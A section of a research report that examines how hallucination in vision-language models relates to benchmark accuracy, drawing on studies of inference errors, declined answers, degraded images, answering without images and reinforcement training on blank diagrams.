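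Even the starting rates are uncertain. *Do You See Me* (2025) annotated the responses of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by hand and found errors of visual perception in 29.0% of its correct answers. Only 54.8% of the correct answers had no errors of any kind. The 29.0% rate is about twice the *MM-THEBench* ceiling, though the two studies used different questions, and human annotators who look at the image can catch errors that a text-only judge misses. If we use 29% instead of 12%, the ten-point fall in accuracy implies only 0.6 more points of hallucination.

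The rate for wrong answers can also be much higher than 35%. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), annotators found visual misreadings in 42 of the 44 chains (95%) that ended in a wrong answer. If the rate is 95% for wrong answers and still 12% for correct ones, the ten-point fall in accuracy implies a rise of 8.3 points in the hallucination rate. On tasks where nearly every failure begins with a misreading, accuracy is a better guide to hallucination than it is on mathematics problems.

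### Within a model and between models

Hallucination and accuracy can be associated at two levels, which are easy to confuse. An item-level association means that a single model's reasoning chains end in a wrong answer more often when they contain a hallucination. A model-level association means that, across many models, those that hallucinate more tend to be less accurate.

The item-level association can hold in every model while the model-level one is absent or reversed. In all three invented models above, a₀ is higher than a₁, so a hallucination goes with a greater risk of error. But the models' hallucination rates are 15%, 20% and 30%, and their accuracies are 58.7%, 64.0% and 65.5%, so accuracy rises with the hallucination rate. This can happen because a₀ and a₁ also differ between models, and those differences can outweigh the effect of h.

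The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring individual behaviour from group totals, such as how individuals voted from polling-station results. Goodman's regression, an established method for such problems, has the same form as the equation for A. Given h and A for many models, it fits a straight line whose value at h = 0 estimates a₀ and at h = 1 estimates a₁. For the three invented models, the estimates are 54% for a₀ and 95% for a₁, which wrongly suggests that hallucination makes a model far more accurate. The method fails here because it requires a₀ and a₁ to be the same in every group. *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (2015) explains that group totals alone can't show whether that condition holds.

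Reversals like this occur in real evaluations too. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) examines whether a measure of similarity between two languages predicts how well a text model carries a skill from one to the other. The correlation was positive within each of three models, ranging from 0.37 to 0.60. It was −0.18 when the researchers pooled all 396 results, because the model with the highest similarity scores performed worst.

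*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) has a closer example, although it measures the quality of reasoning, not hallucination. It scores models' reasoning on 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems by comparing it with reference solutions. Reasoning chains with correct answers scored higher, averaging 42.86 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 35.33 for chains with wrong answers. The paper reports the same trend between models, and process scores do follow accuracy among the five models that write only text, but not across different types of model. Janus-Pro, which can also draw pictures as it reasons, got 0.37% of the text-answer problems right and scored 40.99 for process, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38.29% right and scored 38.13. Text-only models get zero for the visual steps, so the comparison mostly reflects what kind of output each model can produce.

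### Correlations between models

Some studies find a strong link. *ChEF* (2023), an early framework for evaluating vision-language models, reports a strong correlation between hallucination and accuracy on the general benchmark MMBench. Across the 14 models in *MM-THEBench*, the correlation between accuracy on image questions and the H-score, which is higher when there is less hallucination, works out to about 0.85. On video questions, the five models tested rank in the same order on both measures. Part of this agreement comes from the scoring, because when a model satisfies more rubric items, the judge has fewer failures to classify as hallucinations.

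An even higher figure, above 0.96, comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026), but it relates hallucination in the chain to hallucination in the text of the answer. *Reasoning Matters* (2026) reports that answers contain hallucinations more often when the chain already does. Both results suggest that false statements carry over from the chain into descriptive answers, but they don't show how often a false statement changes which option a model picks.

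Other studies find little or no link. Liu and colleagues, who swapped the zoomed crops, plotted accuracy against two measures of how relevant and sufficient the visual evidence in a chain was, and found no consistent relationship across model-task pairs. Uppaal and colleagues also report no correlation between visual faithfulness and accuracy. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) found that even the item-level link was uneven. Correct predictions had valid rationales more often than incorrect ones, but the size of the gap varied with the underlying model.

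Research on text-only models also suggests that accuracy is a weak sign of hallucination, with some reservations. *RFEval* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and whether a model's answer follows from its stated reasoning, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31. But the researchers planted incorrect reasoning in the chains, so a model that followed it faithfully would get the answer wrong, which lowers the correlation. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), on agents that explore databases, found an extremely weak correlation between hallucination and accuracy. Most of its models never hallucinated in the sense it measures, so hallucination rates varied too little to show much of a relationship with accuracy. The broadest comparison is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), which covers 35 models and finds only a weak correlation between the ability to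 find answers in a document and resistance to making them up.

The choice of models probably explains some of the disagreement. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured hallucination rates of 43% to 47% for five older LLaVA models, 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32.7% for its successor, Qwen3-VL-8B. In a sample that includes both LLaVA and Qwen models, better models will tend to hallucinate less. But Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinates more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even though it does better on standard benchmarks. Most of that increase comes from questions that test whether a model refuses a request or resists a misleading one. On questions about objects in the image, the difference is only two points.

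The *MM-THEBench* scores show the same effect of range. In 14 of the 91 pairs of models, the more accurate model has the worse H-score. For instance, Qwen3-VL-235B is five points more accurate than o3 but hallucinates slightly more. All 14 are among the 49 pairs whose accuracies are within 6.2 points of each other. Many of the accuracy drops that researchers have attributed to hallucination are smaller than that, including the decline of about 2 points that Tian and colleagues observed late in the chain.

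## When does accuracy fall without more hallucination?

Accuracy can fall while h in the equation above, the share of chains with a hallucination, stays the same or shrinks. A model may read the image correctly but reason badly, write out too little of its reasoning, decline to answer, or reach its output limit before answering. None of these adds a false statement about the image. One intervention, described later, lowered both hallucination and accuracy. Accuracy drops on blurred and crowded images are harder to classify, because a model that can't make out a detail may guess at it, leave it out, or say that it can't see it.

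### Correct reading, faulty inference

A model that reads the kitchen clock and the note correctly but compares the two times wrongly makes an inference error. In *MIRAGE*, Dong, Ni and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to isolate such errors. They collected about 18,000 questions and had three open models, from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and Llama families, describe the images. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, checked the descriptions. The team kept only questions where the descriptions were consistently accurate but the reasoning was often wrong, then balanced the set across seven topics, including geometry, arithmetic and statistics. That left 1,329 questions, each with a reference reasoning chain that language models drafted and human experts checked.

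The benchmark has three metrics:

- Accuracy is the share of correct final answers, with some tolerance for values that one can only estimate from a chart.
- Factuality compares the model's steps with those in the reference chain. Precision P is the share of the model's steps that the reference contains, recall R is the share of reference steps that the model's chain contains, and the score is 2PR / (P + R). A second score does the same for intermediate claims.
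- For the LLMs Hallucination Score (LHS), three language models grade the whole chain against three wordings of the reference. They grade its facts, logic, completeness, concepts and strategy. A higher score means less hallucination.

Suppose a chain has five steps and the reference has eight. Four of the chain's steps match the reference, and they cover four of the reference's steps. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and factuality is 0.62. Factuality is below 1 mostly because the model left out steps, not because it stated false ones.

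| Model | Accuracy (%) | Step factuality (%) | Claim factuality (%) | LHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 49.7 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2 Flash Thinking | 47.6 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.8 | 47.4 | 44.6 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 0.60 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | 22.9 | 30.7 | 30.2 | 0.51 |

OpenAI's o1 has the highest accuracy but lower factuality than Qwen2.5-VL-72B. As Dong and colleagues suggest, this is probably because o1 writes short summaries of its reasoning.

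R1-OneVision is one of the reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5-VL that Liu and colleagues tested for hallucination. On this benchmark, it scores 5.9 points below its base model, even though comparable models can describe the images accurately. The benchmark favours questions that a Qwen2.5-VL model tends to get wrong, which should, if anything, have hurt the base model. Faulty inference is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the gap, but not the only one, because an accurate description can still omit the angle or label that the question needs. The filter also let some perception errors through. A language model that classified the errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning chains found logical errors on 69% of the questions, misjudged spatial relations on 35% and fabrications on 24%.

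Dong and colleagues call all of these errors "reasoning hallucinations", including the purely logical ones. This broad usage is why their results seem to contradict the idea that accuracy is a weak sign of hallucination. Across models, accuracy correlates at 0.86 to 0.92 with the factuality scores and LHS. Those scores fall whenever a chain departs from a worked solution, whether through a misread clock, a bad deduction or a skipped step, and a chain that departs from the solution will usually miss the answer too. The correlation is therefore good evidence that bad reasoning goes with wrong answers, but little evidence of how often models make false statements about images.

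The word "hallucination" also affects which remedy looks sensible. A sharper picture might help a model that misreads a clock, but it won't help one that places 4:10 after 4:30. Dong and colleagues showed that correcting the chain of reasoning often corrects the answer. They rewrote the reasoning for about 10% of the questions that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B commonly missed, and asked both models to reconsider. Accuracy on these questions rose from 12.1% to 68.5% for GPT-4o and from 10.4% to 72.4% for Qwen. The models still missed about three in ten, even with the corrected reasoning.

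When the answer is itself a claim about the image, as in counting, an inference error does produce a hallucination. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats every incorrect response as a hallucinated answer. One of its tasks is to count objects of the same kind in a crowded photograph. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on this task for all eleven models tested with and without it, by as much as 20.1 points for Qwen3-VL-4B. A language model attributed 20% of the errors made with step-by-step reasoning to skipped objects, 49% to a faulty shortcut, such as assuming a regular pattern, and 31% to losing count partway through. A model that loses count may have seen every object, so better vision wouldn't necessarily have prevented its false answer.

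### Too little working

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions both as text and as pictures of that text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 93.6% correctly from text and 30.7% from pictures. When they had the model transcribe each picture first and then solve its own transcript, it scored 94.8%, which shows that it could read the problems.

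The model wrote much less when the problems were pictures. Its replies averaged 32 characters, compared with 617 for text, which left almost no room to work through a problem. Another result on the same problems is even harder to blame on misreading. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when both the instruction and the problem were in the picture, but 4.5% when only the instruction was moved to the text prompt.

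Sun and colleagues classified 5,245 errors, up to 150 for each pairing of a model and a dataset. GPT-5.2 proposed the categories and people reviewed every change. The main ones were:

- Calculation errors, which rose from 11.1% of all errors with text to 16.7% with pictures.
- Format errors, which rose from 5.9% to 8.0%.
- Errors in recalling concepts or facts, and errors in reasoning, whose shares hardly changed.

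They conclude that picture input leaves knowledge and logic intact but suppresses the working that would catch arithmetic slips. Each category's share of the errors can't establish that alone. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B made about 6 errors per 100 questions with text and 69 with pictures, so an error category whose share stayed the same would have become nearly eleven times as frequent. Their overview of the results also lists reading errors among those that picture input makes worse.

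The recovery after retraining is better evidence. Sun and colleagues collected the model's own reasoning chains for the text problems, kept those with correct answers, and trained it to write the same chains when it saw the pictures. They froze the vision encoder and changed only the language model. Accuracy on pictures rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. Since the encoder hadn't changed, the visual tokens must already have carried enough information to solve nearly all of the problems. In another version, which also trained the encoder, including chains with wrong answers lowered accuracy only from 92.6% to 91.3%, so the model seems to have learned mainly to write out its working. Training only the encoder raised accuracy to 85.3%, so the form in which the image reaches the language model probably matters too.

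Not every model is affected. GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5-8B did about as well on GSM8K when the problems were shown as images as when they were given as text. For the models that are affected, this finding may help explain why Liu and colleagues' models lost accuracy when they kept the format of reasoning but wrote nothing of substance in it.

Newer models also rely on step-by-step reasoning, though much more for some tasks than for others. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. For the main score, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in all. When they cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to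 55.1%, while its score on vision tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Shortened reasoning is therefore a good explanation for a large drop on mathematics problems but a poor one for a large drop on a perception benchmark, unless the model has stopped reasoning altogether. Turning reasoning off in Gemini 3.6 Flash cut its overall score from 44.7% to 8.0%.

### Declining to answer

Most benchmarks assume that every question has an answer, so a model that replies "I can't tell" gets no credit, just as if it had made something up. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built a test in which the evidence doesn't support any answer to about half of the questions. They took questions from existing benchmarks and masked or blurred the relevant part of the image, added contradictory information, or rewrote the question to ask for something that wasn't there.

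They tried one prompt that allowed the model to decline without urging it to, and another that stated consequences for wrong answers. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using step-by-step reasoning on the college-level science and engineering questions. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Ordinary prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 204 | 182 |
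| Answerable, answered incorrectly | 96 | 96 |
| Answerable, declined | 0 | 22 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 4 | 120 |
| Unanswerable, answered anyway | 248 | 132 |

Accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 68.0% to 60.7%, but the number of wrong answers stayed at 96, though not necessarily on the same questions. The 22 questions that the model declined account for the whole drop. The model also gave 116 fewer answers to unanswerable questions, and Madhusudhan and colleagues count such answers as hallucination under insufficient evidence. A standard benchmark contains only answerable questions, so its results would have shown the seven-point loss but not this improvement.

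Caution reduced accuracy less in the other two models. With the same change of prompt, GPT-5's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 64.1% to 63.0%, while the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 4.8% to 39.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B became slightly more accurate. Accuracy fell most when a second agent checked each answer and declined if necessary. With the ordinary prompt, this lowered Claude's accuracy on answerable questions to 37.0%, although the pair declined 88.1% of the unanswerable ones.

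Refusing to answer does not always show good judgement. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA declined 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, but it called almost all questions unanswerable. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested whether models decline spatial questions when something hides the evidence or the viewpoint is misleading. No model exceeded 55% on both precision (the share of its refusals that fell on such questions) and recall (the share of such questions it refused).

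A benchmark can avoid rewarding models that refuse every question by pairing each answerable question with an unanswerable version. The MM-UPD benchmark does this with a score called dual accuracy, which *Dr. No* (2026) also uses. A model earns credit only if it answers the answerable version correctly and declines to answer the other.

### Answers that never arrive

The scoring program marks a response wrong if a long chain of reasoning reaches the token limit before the model answers, if the provider's safety filter blocks the reply, or if the answer is in a form the program doesn't recognise.

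Kelly and colleagues separated missing answers from wrong ones in 58,752 responses. Of the 5,823 failures, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% hit the output limit before giving an answer. Errors in the testing software were negligible. On average, missing answers lowered these models' accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

Some models lose more accuracy this way. Claude Haiku 5.5, which wrote more than 13,000 tokens of reasoning per question on average, hit the limit in 2.0% of its responses. Even that small share can matter, because one of the accuracy drops that *AV-Reasoner* presented as evidence of hallucination was only 0.35 points. Strict scores magnify the effect, because one missing answer out of 16 fails the whole family. If Haiku's missing answers all counted as correct, its main score would rise from 41.6% to 45.6%. Claude Opus 5.5, which refused in 1.6%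 of its responses, would gain 4.4 points if its refusals counted as correct.

Sometimes a model's final answer doesn't match its reasoning. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases where a model made a mistake on a simple text procedure, nearly all from the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result and then wrote a different one as its final answer. Those were not failures of vision, and a similar mistake at the end of a chain of reasoning about a photograph wouldn't be one either.

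Researchers can recover some of the missing answers. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) added "Answer:" to any open model's reply that ended without an answer and let the model continue for a few tokens.

### Small, blurred and crowded images

Kim and Moon also measured what happens when the image gets worse. They tested 27 open models and 6 proprietary ones, mostly with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. They shrank images to as little as 1/32 of their original width and height, blurred them, covered up to 95% of them with grey rectangles, and showed photographs with anywhere from 1 to 50 objects to count. Under heavy blur or covering, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to the level of guessing. Better models weren't immune. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 started about 20 points above the open models at full resolution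 and fell to the same level at the lowest. (Part of a fall at the smallest sizes may have nothing to do with sight, because an image below the minimum size that a model accepts counts as a wrong answer.)

Before the test, Kim and Moon asked each model to predict its accuracy at each level of difficulty. For counting, all 27 open models underestimated how far their accuracy would fall, and 22 of them predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for 1 to 3. A model that doesn't predict more errors in crowded images probably won't warn that it may have missed some objects. For blur, most models overestimated the drop.

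None of these scores shows whether the misperceptions were hallucinations. Suppose the note on the oven is blurred. The model has hallucinated if it writes "the note reads 4:00", but not if it writes "the note is too blurred to read", though it may still get the question wrong. It might also never mention the note and answer that the bread should come out because bread is usually done by ten past four. That answer is wrong too, but the chain contains no false statement about the picture.

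Which of these responses a model gives depends partly on what the test allows. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small models to identify an object inside a red box. Given four options, Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% on clear images to 25%, the level of chance, when fog reduced visibility to about 4 metres. Every wrong choice was a false statement about the image, but the format required the model to choose an option.

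Fauzan and Surya then added a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". With visibility at about 8 metres, the model chose this option 85% of the time. When the fifth option was "I don't know" instead, the model chose it 53% of the time. The fog was the same in both cases, so the number of false statements depended on the option's wording as well as on what the model could see.

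On the yes/no questions, accuracy fell with almost no invented objects. Each object in a box was the subject of two questions, one with the right name (for example, "car") and one with a wrong name. In the thickest fog, three of the models answered "no" to practically everything. They got nearly all of the wrong-name questions right and nearly all of the right-name questions wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. False "yes" answers had almost disappeared, yet on a benchmark like POPE, one might mistake this drop in accuracy for a collapse into hallucination. A "no" about a car that the fog hides is still a claim that the image doesn't support. Whether it is a hallucination depends on whether the term covers false denials or only false assertions, so a study should report the two separately.

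In clear images, most misperceptions lead to false statements. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* by cause, and it attributed 73% to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Fable was also one of the models tested, but Gemini 4 Carbon assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses that were off by one or had a single wrong element.

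One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and the correct answer is four. Answering "five" is a hallucination as defined here, though the word may suggest a bigger error. CHAIR wouldn't count it as one, because the picture contains mugs.

When a model overlooks the detail that decides the answer, it can answer wrongly even though everything its reasoning chain says about the picture is true. Such oversights are common. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for an intuitive reading of a scene. The two largest causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role (20%). Unlike a missed cue, a misidentification always puts something false into the chain or the answer.

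## When does accuracy hold or rise despite hallucination?

A model can misdescribe an image and still answer correctly, and how often it does so depends largely on the question. A false detail may not affect the score if a rough impression of the image is enough or if the question's wording gives the answer away. Training can also raise accuracy without improving perception, because the usual reward goes to any reasoning chain that ends in the correct answer.

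### Questions that need only part of the image

Lan and colleagues randomly deleted visual tokens before they reached the language model, then measured accuracy on POPE, whose questions about whether an object is present seem to require a careful look at the image. With 75% of the tokens gone, accuracy fell by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B. With 25% gone, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B did slightly better than with all of them.

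The surviving tokens may have carried information about the deleted ones, because the vision encoder mixes information from different parts of the image. The researchers therefore also damaged the images themselves, by blacking out part of each one or mixing it with random noise. Across seven open models, POPE accuracy averaged 96% on intact images, 78% with three quarters of the image black, and 51% with no image. Lan and colleagues consider the drop to 78% small for so much damage. But guessing gets 50% on yes/no questions, so the models fell from 46 points above chance to 28, a loss of more than a third.

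They also had the models describe images freely, using a benchmark called AMBER that checks descriptions for invented objects. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on both tests:

| Image | POPE accuracy (%) | Descriptions with an invented object (%) | Annotated content mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97 | 32.8 | 47.6 |
| Half black | 86 | 45.7 | 42.4 |
| Three quarters black | 78 | 33.8 | 36.9 |
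| 50% noise | 91 | 28.2 | 45.3 |
| 75% noise | 71 | 26.7 | 42.6 |
| No image | 50 | 95.5 | 13.4 |

With 75% noise, accuracy fell by 26 points, but fewer descriptions contained an invented object, probably because the model mentioned fewer objects. The invented share of the objects it did mention rose slightly, from 6.8% to 7.6%. In the last row, the model had no image. It answered "no" to every question in a version of the POPE test that also allowed "unknown", which gives 50% accuracy without a single invented object. Yet nearly all of its free descriptions of missing images contained one.

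Next, Lan and colleagues edited only the object in question. They took POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes" and blacked out the object's exact shape, blacked out a box around it, or replaced it with something unrelated. The models had said "yes" to 93–99% of the original questions. They still said "yes" to 67–94% when the exact shape was blacked out and 44–84% when the box was. The box may have had more effect because it hid the object's shape, which is still evidence of what the object was. When the object was replaced, every "yes" was a hallucination, and the share of "yes" answers ranged from 27% for Qwen3-VL-4B to 63% for LLaVA.

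The model can also keep answering "yes" after becoming much less sure of it, and accuracy doesn't reflect the change because it depends only on which answer is more probable. The researchers measured the margin log p(yes) − log p(no), where p is the probability that the model gives each answer. The average margin was 4.56 for the original images, 2.20 with the outline blacked out, 1.05 after replacement and −0.14 with no image. A margin of 4.56 means odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of "yes", and 2.20 means about 9 to 1.

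Changing the questions gave less clear results. With an "unknown" option and 75% noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma 78%, while LLaVA and Qwen3-VL-8B never did. With no image, InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time and the other models never did. In another test, the researchers asked an open question about which objects were present and ranked every possible first token by probability. The correct object's median rank was 85, and it fell to 458 after replacement. They infer that the models represent the object weakly even when it is visible, but the evidence is weak because a description can start with any of several objects, or with "The".

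### High scores with no image

*Mirage: The Illusion of Visual Understanding* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to Dong's MIRAGE benchmark) gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro the questions from six benchmarks without the images, and didn't tell the models that anything was missing. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover academic subjects and general video, while VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and medicine. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones toward the upper end.

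Asadi and colleagues also report that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. Their published counts suggest two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro, unless the counts come from a different run. The model answered 32.1% of MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 77.8%, a gain of 39.9 points.

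The percentages also give credit for guessing. GPT-5.1 got 47.9% on MMMU-Pro without images and 76.0% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. But the questions have four options, and random guessing would get 25%. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this by subtracting the chance level from both scores:

retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

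For GPT-5.1 this gives (47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25), or 45%. Ye and colleagues applied the correction to Qwen2.5-VL-3B on several benchmarks. The table shows the multiple-choice results:

| Benchmark | With image (%) | Without image (%) | Chance (%) | Retention, uncorrected | Retention, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 85% | 66% |
| MMMU | 50.6 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 82% | 62% |
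| MathVista | 72.5 | 51.2 | 33.2 | 71% | 46% |
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 83% | 27% |
| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76% | 0% |
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 47% | −3% |

MathVerse and BLINK look similar before the correction but very different after it, although the estimate for BLINK is rough (95% interval 9% to 45%). Without the image, this model does no better than chance on MMVP and MMStar, so a high score on those two is much better evidence that the model uses the image than a high score on MathVerse.

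The models' written replies are better evidence of hallucination than their scores. Asadi and colleagues asked 200 open-ended questions about images that they never supplied, and used GPT-5 to check whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. On average, the models confidently described the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. When the prompt told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, most confidently described the images 90–100% of the time. Asked which tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate that it had never been shown.

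The paper calls such a description a mirage. It distinguishes mirages from hallucinations because the model invents the whole image instead of a detail within it, and because its answer may be entirely correct. This report counts a mirage as a hallucination, since no image supports it, so a right answer with a mirage is an extreme example of a correct answer with a hallucination in the chain. If most of the benchmark answers came with mirages, a₁ (accuracy on chains with a hallucination) would be about 44–50% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the three benchmarks with published counts. But the researchers counted mirages only on their own 200 questions, and on VQA-RAD they asked for answers of one to three words, which leaves little room for a description.

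When Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subject categories, better in 5 and the same in 2. Benchmark designers often use this kind of guessing to find questions that don't need the image, so they may be missing some of those questions. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that acts as if it can see an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. They acknowledge that this is an inference, and the extra instruction may have changed the model's answers for other reasons.

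The wording of benchmark questions can contain enough clues for a model to answer them without the images. Researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all of the frontier models tested and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations of X-rays it couldn't see. The frontier models hadn't been trained on ReXVQA in the same way, so the result doesn't show that they also answer from the wording alone.

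As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA and changed the models' ranking on the first two. The share removed can overstate the share of faulty questions, because the procedure also deletes good questions that a model guesses correctly. If three models guess independently on a four-option question that needs the image, at least one will be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). Asadi and colleagues advise using the remaining questions only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

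These findings concern what models do without an image. Models might still use an image when they have one, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that when the image is present, a mirage can't be observed from the output alone. The reasoning chain reads the same whether the model took a detail from the image or made it up and happened to be right.

### Learning from blank images

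If a model can answer correctly without seeing, then reinforcement learning can reward it for doing so. Zhang and colleagues tested how far this goes. They trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of about 3,000 geometry problems with diagrams, and damaged the training data in one of three ways:

- They replaced every diagram with a blank image.
- They replaced every diagram with one from another problem.
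- They kept the diagrams but removed the conditions and the question from the text. Some problems remained solvable, because many diagrams show the given values and mark the unknown.

They tested the normally trained and damage-trained models on both the training problems and new ones, each with and without the damage, which makes eight combinations. They then gave all of the models four other mathematics benchmarks with the correct images and full text (scores in %):

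| Model and training data | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | We-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 18.19 | 34.82 | 51.40 | 54.48 | 39.72 |
| 3B, normal | 22.73 | 37.72 | 58.40 | 60.11 | 44.74 |
| 3B, blank images | 20.95 | 35.10 | 56.40 | 56.55 | 42.25 |
| 3B, random images | 20.86 | 35.76 | 58.00 | 55.17 | 42.45 |
| 3B, text removed | 19.97 | 35.53 | 58.50 | 55.34 | 42.34 |
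| 7B, untrained | 27.70 | 45.20 | 67.00 | 63.68 | 50.89 |
| 7B, normal | 28.13 | 47.56 | 70.00 | 68.39 | 53.52 |
| 7B, blank images | 28.39 | 48.86 | 68.50 | 66.84 | 53.15 |
| 7B, random images | 27.27 | 49.90 | 71.40 | 68.33 | 54.23 |
| 7B, text removed | 26.81 | 49.39 | 70.10 | 67.76 | 53.51 |

For the 3B model, each kind of damaged training produced about half the gain of normal training. For the 7B model, blank images produced 86% of the normal gain, and random images produced 0.7 points more than normal training. This suggests that the right diagrams contributed little. It doesn't show that wrong diagrams are better, because the advantage is small, comes from two of the four benchmarks, and has no error range. Blank images also worked about as well as real ones for the 7B model on two other training sets, one of mixed mathematics problems and one of simple shapes.

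Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the few responses that still receive a reward. The untrained 7B model got 9.7% of the Geometry3K problems right with blank images, and training raised this to 14.1%. Some of the successful chains contain sound reasoning from the text, and GRPO makes that reasoning more likely. Most of the other chains are wrong, so training either gives them no reward or discourages them. The results on MathVerse fit this account. Training on blank images improved the 7B model by 3.9 points on questions that state most of the information in text, but by only 1.4 points on questions that put most of it in the diagram.

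Training with GRPO on blank images may also teach the model to invent visual details. Suppose the text gives two angles of a triangle as 50° and 60° and asks for the third. Given a blank image, the model might write "the diagram shows a triangle with its longest side at the bottom", subtract, and answer 70°. Because the answer is correct, GRPO reinforces the invented sentence along with the subtraction.

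The benchmark table doesn't show whether this habit carries over to real images. A gain from training on blank images shows that a model can earn the reward without visual information, but the trained model may still use real images and describe them accurately. Testing this would require checking its statements about real images before and after training, and Zhang and colleagues scored only final answers.

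One of the paper's tests does show that the model trained on blank images still uses the image. With blanks in place of the benchmark images, the 7B version's accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.5%, a loss of 21.6 points. The untrained 7B model lost 21.7 points and the normally trained one 22.8. The normally trained and untrained models both kept 57% of their accuracy without images, so these averages don't support the paper's broader suggestion that reinforcement learning makes models rely more heavily on text.

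### A task that requires looking

Ye and colleagues repeated the blind training on Geometry3K with three runs per condition, using uniform grey images instead of blank ones. When tested with real images, the 3B model gained 23.8 points from normal training (from 17.5% to 41.3%), 12.5 from training on grey images, and 13.7 from training with no image. At 7B, training on grey images produced 78% of the normal gain (95% interval: 64% to 92%). Blind training still produced about half of the normal gain on questions where the untrained 3B model already stated its answer in a form the scorer recognises, so learning the answer format may explain only part of the gain.

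The gains nearly vanished when the researchers removed the images at test time. An improvement can therefore depend on having images during testing even if the model didn't learn it from images.

To find out which skills had improved, they used plots of labelled points and asked for a coordinate in one of three ways. In the easiest version, an arrow marks the point. In the next, the question names it. In the hardest, which they call discovery, the question only describes how the point relates to the others: "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" They tested the 3B models on the first two versions using pairs of plots that differed in one fact, and a model got credit only if it answered correctly for both plots. Training on Geometry3K raised the score on the arrow version by 14.3 points with real images and 13.8 with grey ones. The score on the named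 version hardly changed with real images (+1.8) and fell slightly with grey ones (−2.8).

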